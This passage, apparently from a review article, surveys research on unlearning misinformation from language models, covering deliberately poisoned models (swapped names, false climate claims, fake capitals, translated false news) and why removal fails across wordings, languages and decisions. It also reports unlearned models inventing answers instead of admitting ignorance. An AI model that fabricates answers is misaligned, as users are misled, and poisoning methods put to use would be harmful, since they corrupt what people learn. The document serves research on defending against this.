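Rezaei and colleagues also tried a messier kind of corruption, replacing common names in 3,107 passages from Wikipedia articles with the names of five people from their study. For example, "John" and "George" became "Quincy Jones", and "Madonna" and "Beyoncé" became "Jacques Cousteau". One altered passage reads, "Jacques Cousteau took a hiatus from music in 2010".

Accuracy on the five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method restored it. Gradient ascent reached 32.4%, NPO 31.2% and the KL method 28.4%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that current methods may be unable to repair models this badly degraded, but say the reasons are still unclear. One possible reason is that each passage was mostly accurate except for the name. Training a model to make a sentence about Beyoncé's career less likely doesn't single out the wrong name, and it has little to do with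 the questions about Cousteau's birthplace or occupation.

This matters because a lot of real misinformation looks more like the swapped names than like a list of wrong birthplaces. It attaches mostly accurate material to the wrong subject, as when a genuine photograph has the wrong caption or a real quotation is attributed to the wrong politician.

Even on the standard passages, NPO's success did not carry over well to other models. With Mistral 7B, the false passages reduced accuracy from 52.0% to 35.0%, and NPO brought it back only to 42.5%. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, ran the benchmark again on newer models with different training settings:

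| Model | Original | Corrupted | NPO | Gradient difference | Checkpoint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.8% | 44.3% | 48.5% | 26.1% | 59.4–64.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49.8% | 37.6% | 34.7% | 21.3% | 45.7–47.8% |

NPO recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy in the Llama model and made OLMo slightly worse. The earlier result of 63.9% therefore shows that unlearning can restore accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

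The method in the last column uses a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that a developer saved earlier in training. It starts from a checkpoint θ₀ that has not met the false text, trains it on that text to get θ₁, and subtracts the resulting change from the current model:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{current}} - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The number α sets how much of the change to subtract. Going back to θ₀ would also remove the falsehood, but the model would lose everything else it had learned since.

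The best scores in that column come from the checkpoint saved immediately before the false training. They are less impressive than they look, because the method largely repeats that training and then subtracts it. The result for an early OLMo checkpoint is more informative. That checkpoint had trained on 500 billion tokens, about 3.5 trillion tokens before the false passages were introduced, and subtracting its change still brought accuracy to 45.7%.

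Developers save checkpoints, so the method is practical if they know roughly when a false text entered training. A conspiracy theory that has circulated online for decades probably appears throughout the pretraining data, so there may be no useful checkpoint from before training included it.

### The climate experiment of 2024

RESTOR's questions have short, definite answers. The earlier *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Fore, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covers broader claims, such as those about the role of human emissions in climate change. The models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it compares unlearning with two obvious alternatives.

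The researchers started from existing collections of climate claims, sorted into true and false, and had GPT-4-Turbo write a question for each claim to answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the false claims. Some of the poisoned model's answers were easy to spot as false, such as "Global warming is a hoax" in reply to a question about whether humans cause climate change. Others looked reasonable. One answer, to a question about melting ice caps, was that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993, a period in which NASA recorded a rise of almost four inches.

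The team tried several ways to repair this model, including retrieval from a collection of true claims, fine-tuning on those claims, and unlearning methods that used the false claims as the forget set. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each answer with a true reference answer and labelled it the same, contradictory, or different but compatible. The last column below shows the remainder.

| Model | Matches reference | Contradicts reference | Neither |
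|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 6% | 34% |
| Poisoned | 31% | 42% | 27% |
| Retrieval | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning on true claims | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| Gradient difference | 41% | 11% | 48% |
| Gradient ascent | 24% | 45% | 31% |

Retrieval and fine-tuning brought matches with the reference answers back almost to the original model's level but left more contradictions. Gradient difference came closest to the original model on contradictions, but nearly half its answers neither matched nor contradicted the reference. Plain gradient ascent did not help.

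The difference probably comes from what each method trains on. Fine-tuning on true claims teaches the model the content of good answers, which it then states more often and sometimes misapplies to new questions. Unlearning makes false claims less likely without supplying better ones, so the model can meet that objective with answers that are vague or slightly off the point and so don't contradict anything.

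Llama-3 mostly stopped saying anything relevant about the climate after gradient ascent. The experimenters poisoned and repaired the model with low-rank adapters, and gradient ascent reduced contradictions to 2%, below the original model's 12% and the best result of any method they tried. But the repaired model's answers matched the reference only 16% of the time, against 65% for the original. When the test questions came from the false claims, it contradicted those claims in only 11% of its answers, down from 66%.

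Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the most effective way to reduce harmful output. That conclusion is fair for gradient difference if harmful output means contradicting the truth. But someone who asks what is causing sea levels to rise also wants the correct answer, and retrieval and fine-tuning gave it more often. A developer could unlearn the false claims and then train on true ones, but the experiment did not include that combination.

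### Whether the model falls back on earlier knowledge

The climate results were more encouraging than those on *TOFU*. Fore and colleagues suggested that this was because Llama-2 had been trained on a great deal of accurate text about the climate before they poisoned it, so after unlearning it still had information that it could "fall back to". A model that forgets one of the invented authors in *TOFU* has no earlier information about that author.

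If Fore and colleagues are right, an unlearned model should go back to the answers it gave before the poisoning. Their figures support this only in part. After gradient difference, Llama-3 contradicted the false claims exactly as often as the original model had, and its answers grew from about 30 tokens to about 160, close to the original's 200. This looks like a return to earlier behaviour, but the model matched the true reference answers only 42% of the time, well short of 65%. The comparison with *TOFU* is also loose, because the two experiments differ in more than whether the model knew the subject. As Fore and colleagues point out, a question about an author's birthplace has one strict answer, while a question about the role of carbon can have many.

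RESTOR is a better test because the model answers the same questions before the false training and after unlearning. The hypothesis predicts the link found between prior knowledge and recovery. NPO's success also shows that the false passages had hidden many true answers without erasing them, because unlearning used only false documents, which could not have taught the model those answers again.

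But prior knowledge is not enough by itself. Gradient ascent started from the same corrupted model as NPO and recovered only 19% of the lost answers, so most of the knowledge was there and the method failed to recover it. In the name-swapping condition, the model had originally known the five people as well as any others, yet nothing brought the answers back. A more accurate hypothesis would be that prior knowledge makes recovery possible, while the method and the kind of corruption determine whether it happens.

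Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by planting two sets of false claims in one model, both written in the same style, one about familiar subjects and the other about invented ones. If the hypothesis holds, the same unlearning method should restore true answers about the familiar subjects and produce guesses about the invented ones.

### Admitting that the answer is gone

A model with no earlier answer to fall back on can still respond "I don't know". In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied whether unlearned models do this. They use a definition of honesty from earlier research on language models, which requires both self-knowledge and self-expression. Self-knowledge means that a model can recognise what it does and doesn't know, and self-expression means that it reports this consistently. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model intends to deceive.

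By one definition, an honestly unlearned model keeps its abilities and its honesty on everything outside the forget set. On the forget set, it has lost the knowledge, says so, and keeps saying so when asked again. A model fails if it confidently reproduces the forgotten material, invents a substitute, or says "I don't know" but abandons that answer after a mild follow-up. The new wrong answers that gradient ascent produced in RESTOR would count as dishonest by this standard.

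Gu and colleagues tested nine methods, mainly on the model Zephyr-7B, using questions about dangerous biology from the WMDP benchmark. They counted how often each model declined to answer an open-ended question. When a model declined, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and counted how often it declined again.

They also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to multiple-choice questions. A model might pick that option only because it comes last, so in a control condition they replaced its text with "I like the weather in California." A model that picks the fifth option for its meaning should stop picking it after this change.

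None of the existing methods passed:

- RMU, which steers forget-set representations toward a random direction, removed the knowledge and kept other abilities intact. But the model declined only 1.4% of the open questions, slightly fewer than before unlearning, and made up answers to others. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it invented a description of the drug.
- Training a model to say "I don't know" produced more refusals, but the model could still pick the right answers in multiple-choice questions. When the researchers applied this training after RMU, the model declined 63% of open questions, and only 26% were still refusals after the follow-up.
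- Models trained with gradient ascent and NPO often chose "I don't know", but they chose the sentence about California about as often. With the options in random order, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, and pure guessing would give 20%.

The NPO model was also badly damaged. On a general-knowledge test it gave 53 correct answers, compared with 1,591 for the original, and it followed none of the test instructions. The same objective restored true answers in RESTOR. Gu and colleagues downloaded an existing NPO model instead of tuning one for their test, so the damage may have come as much from that model's training settings as from NPO itself.

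Their proposed remedy, ReVa, starts from a model already trained with RMU. They gave this model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois, has in his brain. They recorded the model's internal state just before it declined each question and averaged the results. They then trained the model to move toward this average state when processing forget-set text, whereas RMU had pushed it toward a random state. This training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for training on refusals.

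With ReVa, the model declined 61% of the open questions at first and 45% after the follow-up. Its general knowledge was unharmed. When ReVa was applied after a different method from the RMU family, the model declined 64% at first and 63% after the follow-up. ReVa did not improve the multiple-choice results, where the model chose "I don't know" only 7% of the time. In a longer test with reworded follow-ups, refusals fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth, so someone who kept asking would usually get an answer of some kind.

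The follow-up figures may also overstate how well the method works. The prompt asked for "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" counted as holding firm, so a model that tends to agree would score well. When Gu and colleagues asked models whether their own earlier answers were reasonable, ReVa models said "Yes" more often than the original model did, which is consistent with such a tendency. A follow-up in which holding firm required a "No" would help settle this.

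Gu and colleagues ran all their unlearning experiments on WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, and none on false claims. Their test rewards refusal, which suits dangerous knowledge. But if it were used for false claims, a model that went back to correctly saying Aaron Burr was born in Newark would score worse than one that said it had no idea. A fairer test for false claims would give full marks for the true answer, some credit for a consistent "I don't know", and none for a new falsehood.

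## Removing a claim rather than one wording of it

An unlearning test can reward true answers and still miss a false claim if it asks about the claim in too few ways. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues found that after NPO removed a sentence about an invented author's books, the model expressed the same fact in other words. The range of questions a test needs depends on whether the developer wants to remove a sentence, the claim it makes, or the ways the model uses that claim.

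A claim is what a sentence asserts, and it can be worded in many ways. "Blue light from screens causes bixonimania," its German translation, and "You can get bixonimania from the blue light of a screen" all make the same claim. An experimenter can check whether a model still produces one of these sentences by typing its first few words and seeing how the model continues, but this checks only one wording. A test for the claim therefore needs wordings, question formats and languages that the forget set did not contain.

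A model can also use a claim without stating it. It might advise someone with sore eyes to buy a screen filter, or leave conjunctivitis out of a list of likely causes. To detect this, an experimenter has to set a task whose result depends on the claim.

All these tests should run on the version of the model that people will use. Developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantization. Mishra and Mehreen (2026) explain in *QUAIL* that this can bring removed content back, because unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly and rounding can cancel those changes.

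### Scientific claims in two wordings

In *TOFU* and RESTOR, researchers planted the text they later tried to remove. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) instead uses claims that a model had probably picked up in ordinary pretraining. Its benchmark, SciUnlearn, draws on papers from Dolma, a public text collection used to train the open model OLMo. It covers 170 claims from computer science papers, 127 from medical papers and 141 from retracted papers. A retraction does not prove every claim in a paper false, but the experiment only needs claims that someone might want to remove.

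GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each: two multiple-choice, two true/false, two fill-in-the-blank and two assertion–reason questions. An assertion–reason question gives a statement and a reason, and the model has to judge whether each is true and whether the reason explains the statement. Paul and colleagues divided the questions into two sets with different wordings, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. If unlearning removes the claim, scores should fall on both sets.

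They also used two retain sets. One covers claims from a closely related paper that the original paper cites. The other covers background information from the original paper, such as context, but not its claims.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers before and after unlearning. The last column is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. NPO here includes a retain term. The table leaves out two of the eight runs. In those two, accuracy on the other wording fell by less than five points.

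| Model, method and set unlearned | Unlearned wording | Other wording | Cited papers | Same papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference, first set | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 87 → 86 | 88 → 92 | 59 → 59 |
| OLMo, gradient difference, second set | 85 → 44 | 88 → 55 | 87 → 68 | 88 → 80 | 59 → 56 |
| OLMo, NPO, first set | 88 → 63 | 85 → 75 | 87 → 69 | 88 → 89 | 59 → 55 |
| Llama 3, gradient difference, first set | 85 → 68 | 76 → 75 | 84 → 85 | 93 → 94 | 65 → 65 |
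| Llama 3, NPO, first set | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 84 → 66 | 93 → 80 | 65 → 51 |
| Llama 3, NPO, second set | 76 → 2 | 85 → 44 | 84 → 81 | 93 → 96 | 65 → 56 |

In the first row, OLMo lost 43 points on the questions it had trained to forget and 6 on the reworded ones. One can express this as a ratio:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{fall on the other wording}}{\text{fall on the unlearned wording}}$$

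Transfer is 1 if forgetting spreads fully to the other wording and 0 if it doesn't spread at all. For OLMo with gradient difference on the first set, transfer was 0.14 for the retracted papers, 0.11 for the medical papers and 0.03 for computer science. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings but leave the claim in place.

The runs with high transfer also did more damage. Unlearning the second set with gradient difference raised transfer in OLMo to 0.82 but lowered accuracy on the cited papers from 87% to 68%. After unlearning the first set with NPO, Llama did even worse on the reworded questions than on those it had been trained to forget. Its general knowledge score also fell from 65% to 51%, so the method damaged much more than the model's knowledge of a few scientific claims.

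The last row is closer to what a developer would want, since scores fell sharply on both wordings and held up on both retain sets. But the retain term trains on questions from those sets, so MMLU is the more independent check, and the MMLU score fell by eight points. The 2% score is also suspiciously low, because a model that had never read the papers would get about half the true/false questions right by guessing. NPO seems to have trained Llama either to avoid the correct answers or to reply in a form that the exact-match scoring rejected, and Llama could do either while still knowing the answers.

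### What the two sets can and cannot separate

A closer look at the question formats weakens the case that the claims survived intact. For the computer science papers, Paul and colleagues counted errors by format after gradient difference on the first set:

| Format | Errors, unlearned wording | Errors, other wording |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 68 of 101 | 0 of 101 |
| Assertion–reason | 86 of 170 | 30 of 170 |
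| Fill-in-the-blank | 49 of 127 | 22 of 127 |
| Multiple-choice | 21 of 138 | 9 of 138 |

The true/false result, which looks like perfect survival of the claim under rewording, could simply come from the model answering "False" more often. In the examples that Paul and colleagues print, the first true/false question about a claim is a correct statement and the second is an incorrect one. If the researchers split the pairs in that order, unlearning the first set made the answer "True" less likely. The model could then get every question in the second set right by answering "False", whether or not it retained the claim.

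The other formats still show a gap, so the model probably forgets less than the whole claim. A fairer test would put both correct and incorrect statements in each set.

Paul and colleagues also tried 50 open-ended questions, a format absent from the unlearning data. The target answers became less likely after gradient difference, with their average negative log-probability rising from 1.39 to 2.59. This suggests that some forgetting spreads to new formats, but a general loss of fluency would produce the same rise, and the comparison has no open-ended questions about other papers to check for that.

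Forgetting spread to the other wording more often for papers with few citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that other texts repeat the claims of a well-known paper, so the model learns them from many sources and unlearning with a few questions cannot remove them. If so, an obscure falsehood would be easier to remove than a famous one. But RESTOR found that models recovered true answers most reliably on subjects they knew well, so a model may be least able to replace a false claim with the truth where the claim is easiest to remove.

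### False news in nine languages

Translation changes the words of a sentence but keeps the claim, so it is a harder test of unlearning than paraphrase. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, took 100 real news stories and added something false to each. For example, they took a story about an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and added that some works contained hidden messages designed to manipulate visitors. They then used GPT-4o to expand each real story into 100 articles and each falsified story into 20.

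The researchers kept the real articles in English and translated the false ones into German, French, Chinese and Russian, which have plenty of text for training, and into Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian, which have much less. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each on the real news plus the false news in one language. One copy got the false news in English, and the other eight each got a translation. The translations imitate a case where a developer's filters catch false articles in English but miss them in other languages.

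Every model then answered 100 questions about the false material in each of the nine languages. When the question was in the language of the false articles, at least 60 answers repeated the falsehood. When the articles and questions were in two different high-resource languages, the count was often above 40. False news learned in Hausa transferred less to other languages. The model trained on it repeated it 82 times when asked in Hausa and at most 11 times when asked in any other language.

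To remove the stories, Lu and Koehn used gradient difference on newly written articles, so the forget set did not repeat the training text. They stopped early if answers about the real news got more than 20% worse. When the false news had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers in every language. A developer who tested only that case would think the problem solved. For false news in other languages, the outcome depended heavily on the language of the forget set:

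| Language of the forget set | Asked in English | Asked in the source language | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller falls, some increases |
| Source language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | – | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half source | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

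Unlearning in English brought the largest increases in Armenian. The 55% fall in the source language came early, and further training did not improve on it.

The increases are the most worrying part of the table. The twenty other languages ranged from Spanish and Japanese to Kabyle and Lingala. False answers became rarer in the three that Lu and Koehn checked, so someone who checked only those three would have reported success while the model was repeating the stories more often in English. The 117% figure needs some care, because a language that starts with few false answers needs only a few more to double its count.

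To explain their results, Lu and Koehn looked at which language the models answered in. When asked about false news in a high-resource language, the models mostly replied in English or in the language of the question. When asked in a low-resource language, they often replied in the language of the false articles. Lu and Koehn infer that questions in high-resource languages draw on knowledge shared across languages, which unlearning in English can affect, while questions in low-resource languages draw on something closer to the original text. This would explain why the combination worked, but not why unlearning in twenty unrelated languages increased the false answers. Lu and Koehn suggest that it pushed the stories "behind language barriers", but this mostly redescribes the result.

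The combined method also did the least harm to the models' other abilities. On translated mathematics and science questions, accuracy stayed at 92% in English and fell from 77% to 75% in Chinese. Unlearning only in the source language lowered accuracy to 67% in English and 30% in Chinese, and from 30% to 7% in Hausa. Some of that method's apparent success in low-resource languages may therefore be because the models could no longer answer most questions.

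A developer using the combined method has to know which language the falsehood came from. Lu and Koehn propose identifying it by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. For the model trained on false news in Armenian, those articles had a perplexity of 1.09 in Armenian, compared with 3.43 for an ordinary Llama 3. This signal is clear when the model was trained on the story in only one language, but it would be much weaker for a rumour that has circulated in dozens.

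### A benchmark with 174 languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested far more languages, in 174 combinations of language and script. Most of their facts concern fictitious people, many of them from *TOFU*, so they tested how forgetting spreads rather than false news as such. They trained 81 models, covering 27 training languages in each of three model families. As in *TOFU*, they compared each with a model trained without the facts to be forgotten.

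Let *p* be the probability of the correct answer under the model before unlearning (*p*_before), after unlearning (*p*_after) and under the comparison model (*p*_comparison). Skow and colleagues measure what is left of a fact by

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{comparison}}}{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{comparison}}}$$

*R* is 1 if unlearning has had no effect and 0 if it has matched the comparison model. They stoped each unlearning run once it had closed about 95% of the gap to the comparison model in the training language, so that no method could look better by running longer. They then asked the questions and scored the answers in other languages, leaving out any language in which the model had never learned the facts well enough to test.

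| Method | Average removal in other languages | Languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

With RMU, a fact that had almost disappeared in the training language kept three quarters of its original advantage in the worst other language. That language was often a major one. Skow and colleagues found that it was Russian for 27 of 70 models after RMU. Gradient difference did best, but a figure above 100% means it pushed answers below the level of a model that had never learned them. This overshooting fits the method's tendency to damage more than its target.

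When the question changed language but the answer stayed in the training language, all three methods removed between 91% and 96% on average. Leaks were larger when the answer changed language too.

Unlearning a fact in one alphabet can leave it almost intact in another. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. For one fact about an author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script. English phrasing had a milder effect. After unlearning, the probability of the correct answer was 0.83 for a request that began "Tell me the full name of the author" and 0.62 for a "What is" question with the same content.

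An obvious response is to unlearn in every language the model knows. Skow and colleagues tried this on nine models that had learned the facts in six languages each:

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully revealed a forgotten fact | Gibberish answers |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% |
| Best three | 20% | 13% |
| All six | 14% | 17% |

Unlearning in more languages reduced leakage but produced more gibberish, and even with all six languages, about one answer in seven still revealed the fact. A developer with a limited budget has to choose languages carefully, because the three that work best individually do not necessarily work best together. For Llama, unlearning in such a trio led to slightly more leakage than unlearning in trios that Skow and colleagues picked at random. Their own method, COVER, compares how the model represents translations of harmless sentences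 and picks languages whose representations together lie close to those of the remaining languages. It left 8% to 27% less of the facts accessible in other languages than an average choice of three. On real news articles with human translations, the gain was at most about 6%.

These results complicate Lu and Koehn's advice to combine English with the source language. Each of their models was trained on the false news in a single language, whereas the models in the table above learned each fact in six. A widespread falsehood is more like the second case, so it has no single source language to combine with English.

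### Guess the Capital

Every test so far has used direct questions about the removed content. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied whether a model's direct answer about a false claim predicts what it does when a decision depends on that claim. Earlier benchmarks had tested whether a changed fact carries over to related questions.

Researchers trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained the same models on the same text with the true capitals. Then they had each model play a guessing game that did not appear in the training data.

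The board shows eight cities: the true capital, the planted one and six others. A simple program tries to pick the capital using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question lists four of the cities and amounts to "Is the capital of France one of these?" Every city has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. The program's rule never changes, so any difference in its choices must come from the model's answers.

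Any two patterns differ in exactly four places, so the program can recover from one wrong answer. Here is an example with three of the eight cities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin (planted) | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model's answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

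Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different answers for Paris and Berlin. This model answered questions 1 and 2 as if the capital were Berlin, and 5 and 6 as if it were Paris. Its answers differ on two questions from those expected for Paris, and likewise for Berlin and Madrid, so the program has to break the tie using the model's confidence in each answer. The program can therefore match a model that mixes true and false information to a city that its training never named as the capital of France.

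The direct test compared the probabilities each model assigned to the true capital and the planted one as endings to a sentence. The table gives results for four of the eight models. In the last two columns, the first figure is for training on true statements and the second is for training on false ones.

| Model | Prefers planted capital when asked directly | Planted capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen in the game |
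|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

On the direct test, all four models seem to have learned the false claim almost completely, and the test does not distinguish between them. In the game, Qwen3.5 behaves nearly as if it had never been exposed to the false statements, while Gemma loses 26 points of accuracy. Most of Gemma's additional errors were other cities, as in the Madrid example, rather than the planted capital.

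Error correction accounts for some of the gap between direct answers and decisions, but the gap also appears in individual yes-or-no questions. When the correct answer depended on which of the two cities was the capital, the smallest Qwen model gave the answer that fit the planted capital 42% of the time after training on false statements, compared with 27–29% after training on true ones. A likely reason is that the direct test closely resembles the training statements, while the yes-or-no questions do not. The direct test is therefore closer to a test for a sentence than to a test for a claim.

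How much the false capital affected later reasoning also depended on the form of the task. Tian and Rizoiu asked three mid-sized Qwen models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models had to name the capital first, 63 of 231 answers gave the currency or continent of the planted city. When they gave only the final answer, just one did. A planted claim may do little harm until a user asks the model to write out its steps.

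### Passing the direct test

The direct test can also make a model look better than it is. With half as many false statements in the training data, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so the direct test would have found nothing wrong in those cases. But they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. There were about three comparable switches between two models that had both been trained on true statements.

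This can happen because the direct test checks only which city the model ranks first. For the capitals that passed, the true name was about a hundred million times as likely per token as the planted one before the false training, and only about 1.2 times as likely afterwards. The test recorded no change, although the model's preference for the truth had almost disappeared.

This matters for unlearning because a developer usually checks whether the false answer still ranks first, and an unlearned model could pass that check by the same small margin. Reporting the margin as well as the top answer would take no extra work.

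### Correcting the answer without repairing the decisions

Tian and Rizoiu next tried to undo the false training. Continued training on text that did not mention the countries concerned increased the number of answers that began with the planted city from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements corrected the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the model had learned the falsehoods.

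In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on false statements in place of the true ones. After correction, it preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but in the game it picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected by chance. A model that had trained on true statements all along and then received the same correction picked the true capital 88.4% of the time.

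The corrected model rarely went back to the planted capital, choosing it on only 25 of 825 boards. But its yes-or-no answers had become almost useless, since it said "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. Tian and Rizoiu say the correction restored the fact but not the decisions based on it. However, these same models had picked the true capital in 81–94% of games before the correction. The correction itself seems to have broken an ability that the false training had left mostly intact, and it did so only in models that had been through that training.

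When the false statements had instead appeared alongside the true ones, the damage was much smaller. Accuracy in the game fell from 89% to 83%, and the corrected models did not consistently do worse than those never trained on falsehoods. This setup is probably closer to the web, where false claims usually appear alongside true ones. The near-chance result shows that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make useless decisions, but not how common this is. It comes from one small model in three runs, and similar experiments with Llama and Gemma were inconclusive because models never trained on falsehoods also lost the ability to play.

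The correction in these experiments is further training that makes true statements more likely. It is not unlearning, because it has no forget term. Tian and Rizoiu did not test gradient difference, NPO or any other unlearning method, either on capitals or in the same paper's study of misleading posts about Australian bushfires. Their game would suit such a test well. A researcher could plant false capitals, unlearn them, and compare the model's choices with those of a model trained only on the true ones. Counting how often the model still outputs "Berlin" would not be enough, since even before unlearning that count is a poor guide to the model's choices.

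## What happens to true knowledge close to the claim

Removing a claim in every wording and language means changing more of the model than removing one sentence, and this puts more true knowledge at risk. The knowledge close to the claim is presumably the most exposed, but "close" has several meanings. Take the false claim that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, causes autism. The statements in this table are all true, and each is close to the claim in a different way:

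| What it shares with the claim | True statement |
|---|---|
| Subject | Two doses of the MMR vaccine prevent about 97% of measles cases. |
| Vocabulary and sentence pattern | The yellow fever vaccine can cause headaches. |
| Logical link | Autism is no more common in vaccinated children than in unvaccinated ones. |
| Source document | *The Lancet* published a study of twelve children in 1998. |

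The 1998 study, since retracted, started the scare, and an article that repeats the false claim may well give the study's journal and date correctly. A true statement can also be close to the false claim in several ways at once. "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" shares the claim's subject, its logic and nearly all its words, and a model can't state it without some knowledge of the false claim.

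Ordinary retain sets cover only some of the ways a true fact can be close to the claim. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) lists three kinds of neighbour that researchers have used. Direct neighbours are entities linked to the forgotten one. Indirect neighbours are entities of the same sort, such as other Italian historians when the target is the historian Benedetto Varchi. Syntactic neighbours are questions of the same form, such as "When was Donald Trump born?" and "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" The first two kinds correspond to a shared subject and the third to a shared sentence pattern. None is defined by logical links or a shared document, although one of SciUnlearn's retain sets comes close to the shared-document kind because it covers the background of the same papers. Some experiments use general text from Wikipedia, which tests these four kinds of closeness only by accident.

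### Which neighbours suffer

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures closeness by comparing the numbers the model computes internally for each retain example with those for the forget set. After unlearning, the answers to the closest examples differed most from the original model's. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) reports a related result for whole datasets. Its estimate of how hard a forget set is to unlearn was about 50% higher when the retain set was similar in meaning to the forget set.

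How much unlearning harms nearby knowledge may depend more on sentence pattern than on subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* cites earlier work in which unlearning harmed answers to questions of the same form more than answers to other neighbouring questions. If that holds for misinformation, unlearning "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" could harm answers about the side effects of other vaccines more than answers about measles.

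*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a fact was harder to unlearn when the training passage mixed it with facts the model was supposed to keep than when the passage gave each fact its own sentence. A parent's account of a child's diagnosis is much more like the mixed passage.

Filling the retain set with near neighbours of the claim can help protect true knowledge, but the effect depends on how many are used. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), sets of 10 or 20 very close examples gave too little protection. A moderate number worked best, and performance fell again at 80, when the set included less relevant examples.

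A general benchmark can miss this damage. *RA²* (2026) describes a method that protects neighbouring knowledge with reference points built from retained text. Using 512 reference points instead of 5,000 lowered accuracy on one set of neighbouring questions from 41.8% to 37.0%, but barely changed the MMLU score.

### Knowledge holes

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) look for knowledge losses that standard benchmarks miss. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question whose answer is not in the forget set, and which the original model answered well but the unlearned model answers badly.

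The researchers tested four methods on two forget sets. The first set held 50 harmful samples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. They removed these from Mistral-7B with the KL method, with NPO plus a retain term, and with LLMU, which combines gradient difference with training that pairs harmful questions with irrelevant answers. All three methods used TruthfulQA as the retain set. The second set was a collection of biology papers, for which they tested an existing version of Zephyr-7B from which RMU had removed dangerous knowledge.

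To generate questions adjacent to the forget set, a language model was given four or five keywords from each sample and wrote harmless questions about them. A sample about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. A filter removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set, leaving 161 for the first forget set and 105 for the second. GPT-4o mini then scored each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete reply or gibberish.

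| Method | Adjacent questions scored 1 | Searched-for questions scored 1 | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| KL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The original models never scored 1 on an adjacent question. The 75.2% is the worst of four results, but it is a genuine failure rate for this type of question, because Ko and colleagues wrote the questions without checking how any unlearned model would answer them.

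To find failures further from the forget set, the researchers trained another model to write questions. They rewarded it for variety and for valid questions that made the unlearned model reply with gibberish. They kept only the questions that had earned the top score, then removed those that overlapped with the forget set or with each other. For RMU this left 75 questions, and the unlearned model failed 74 of them (98.7%) in the final test. Because the questions were chosen for having made the model fail before, this result shows that the failures are repeatable but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one.

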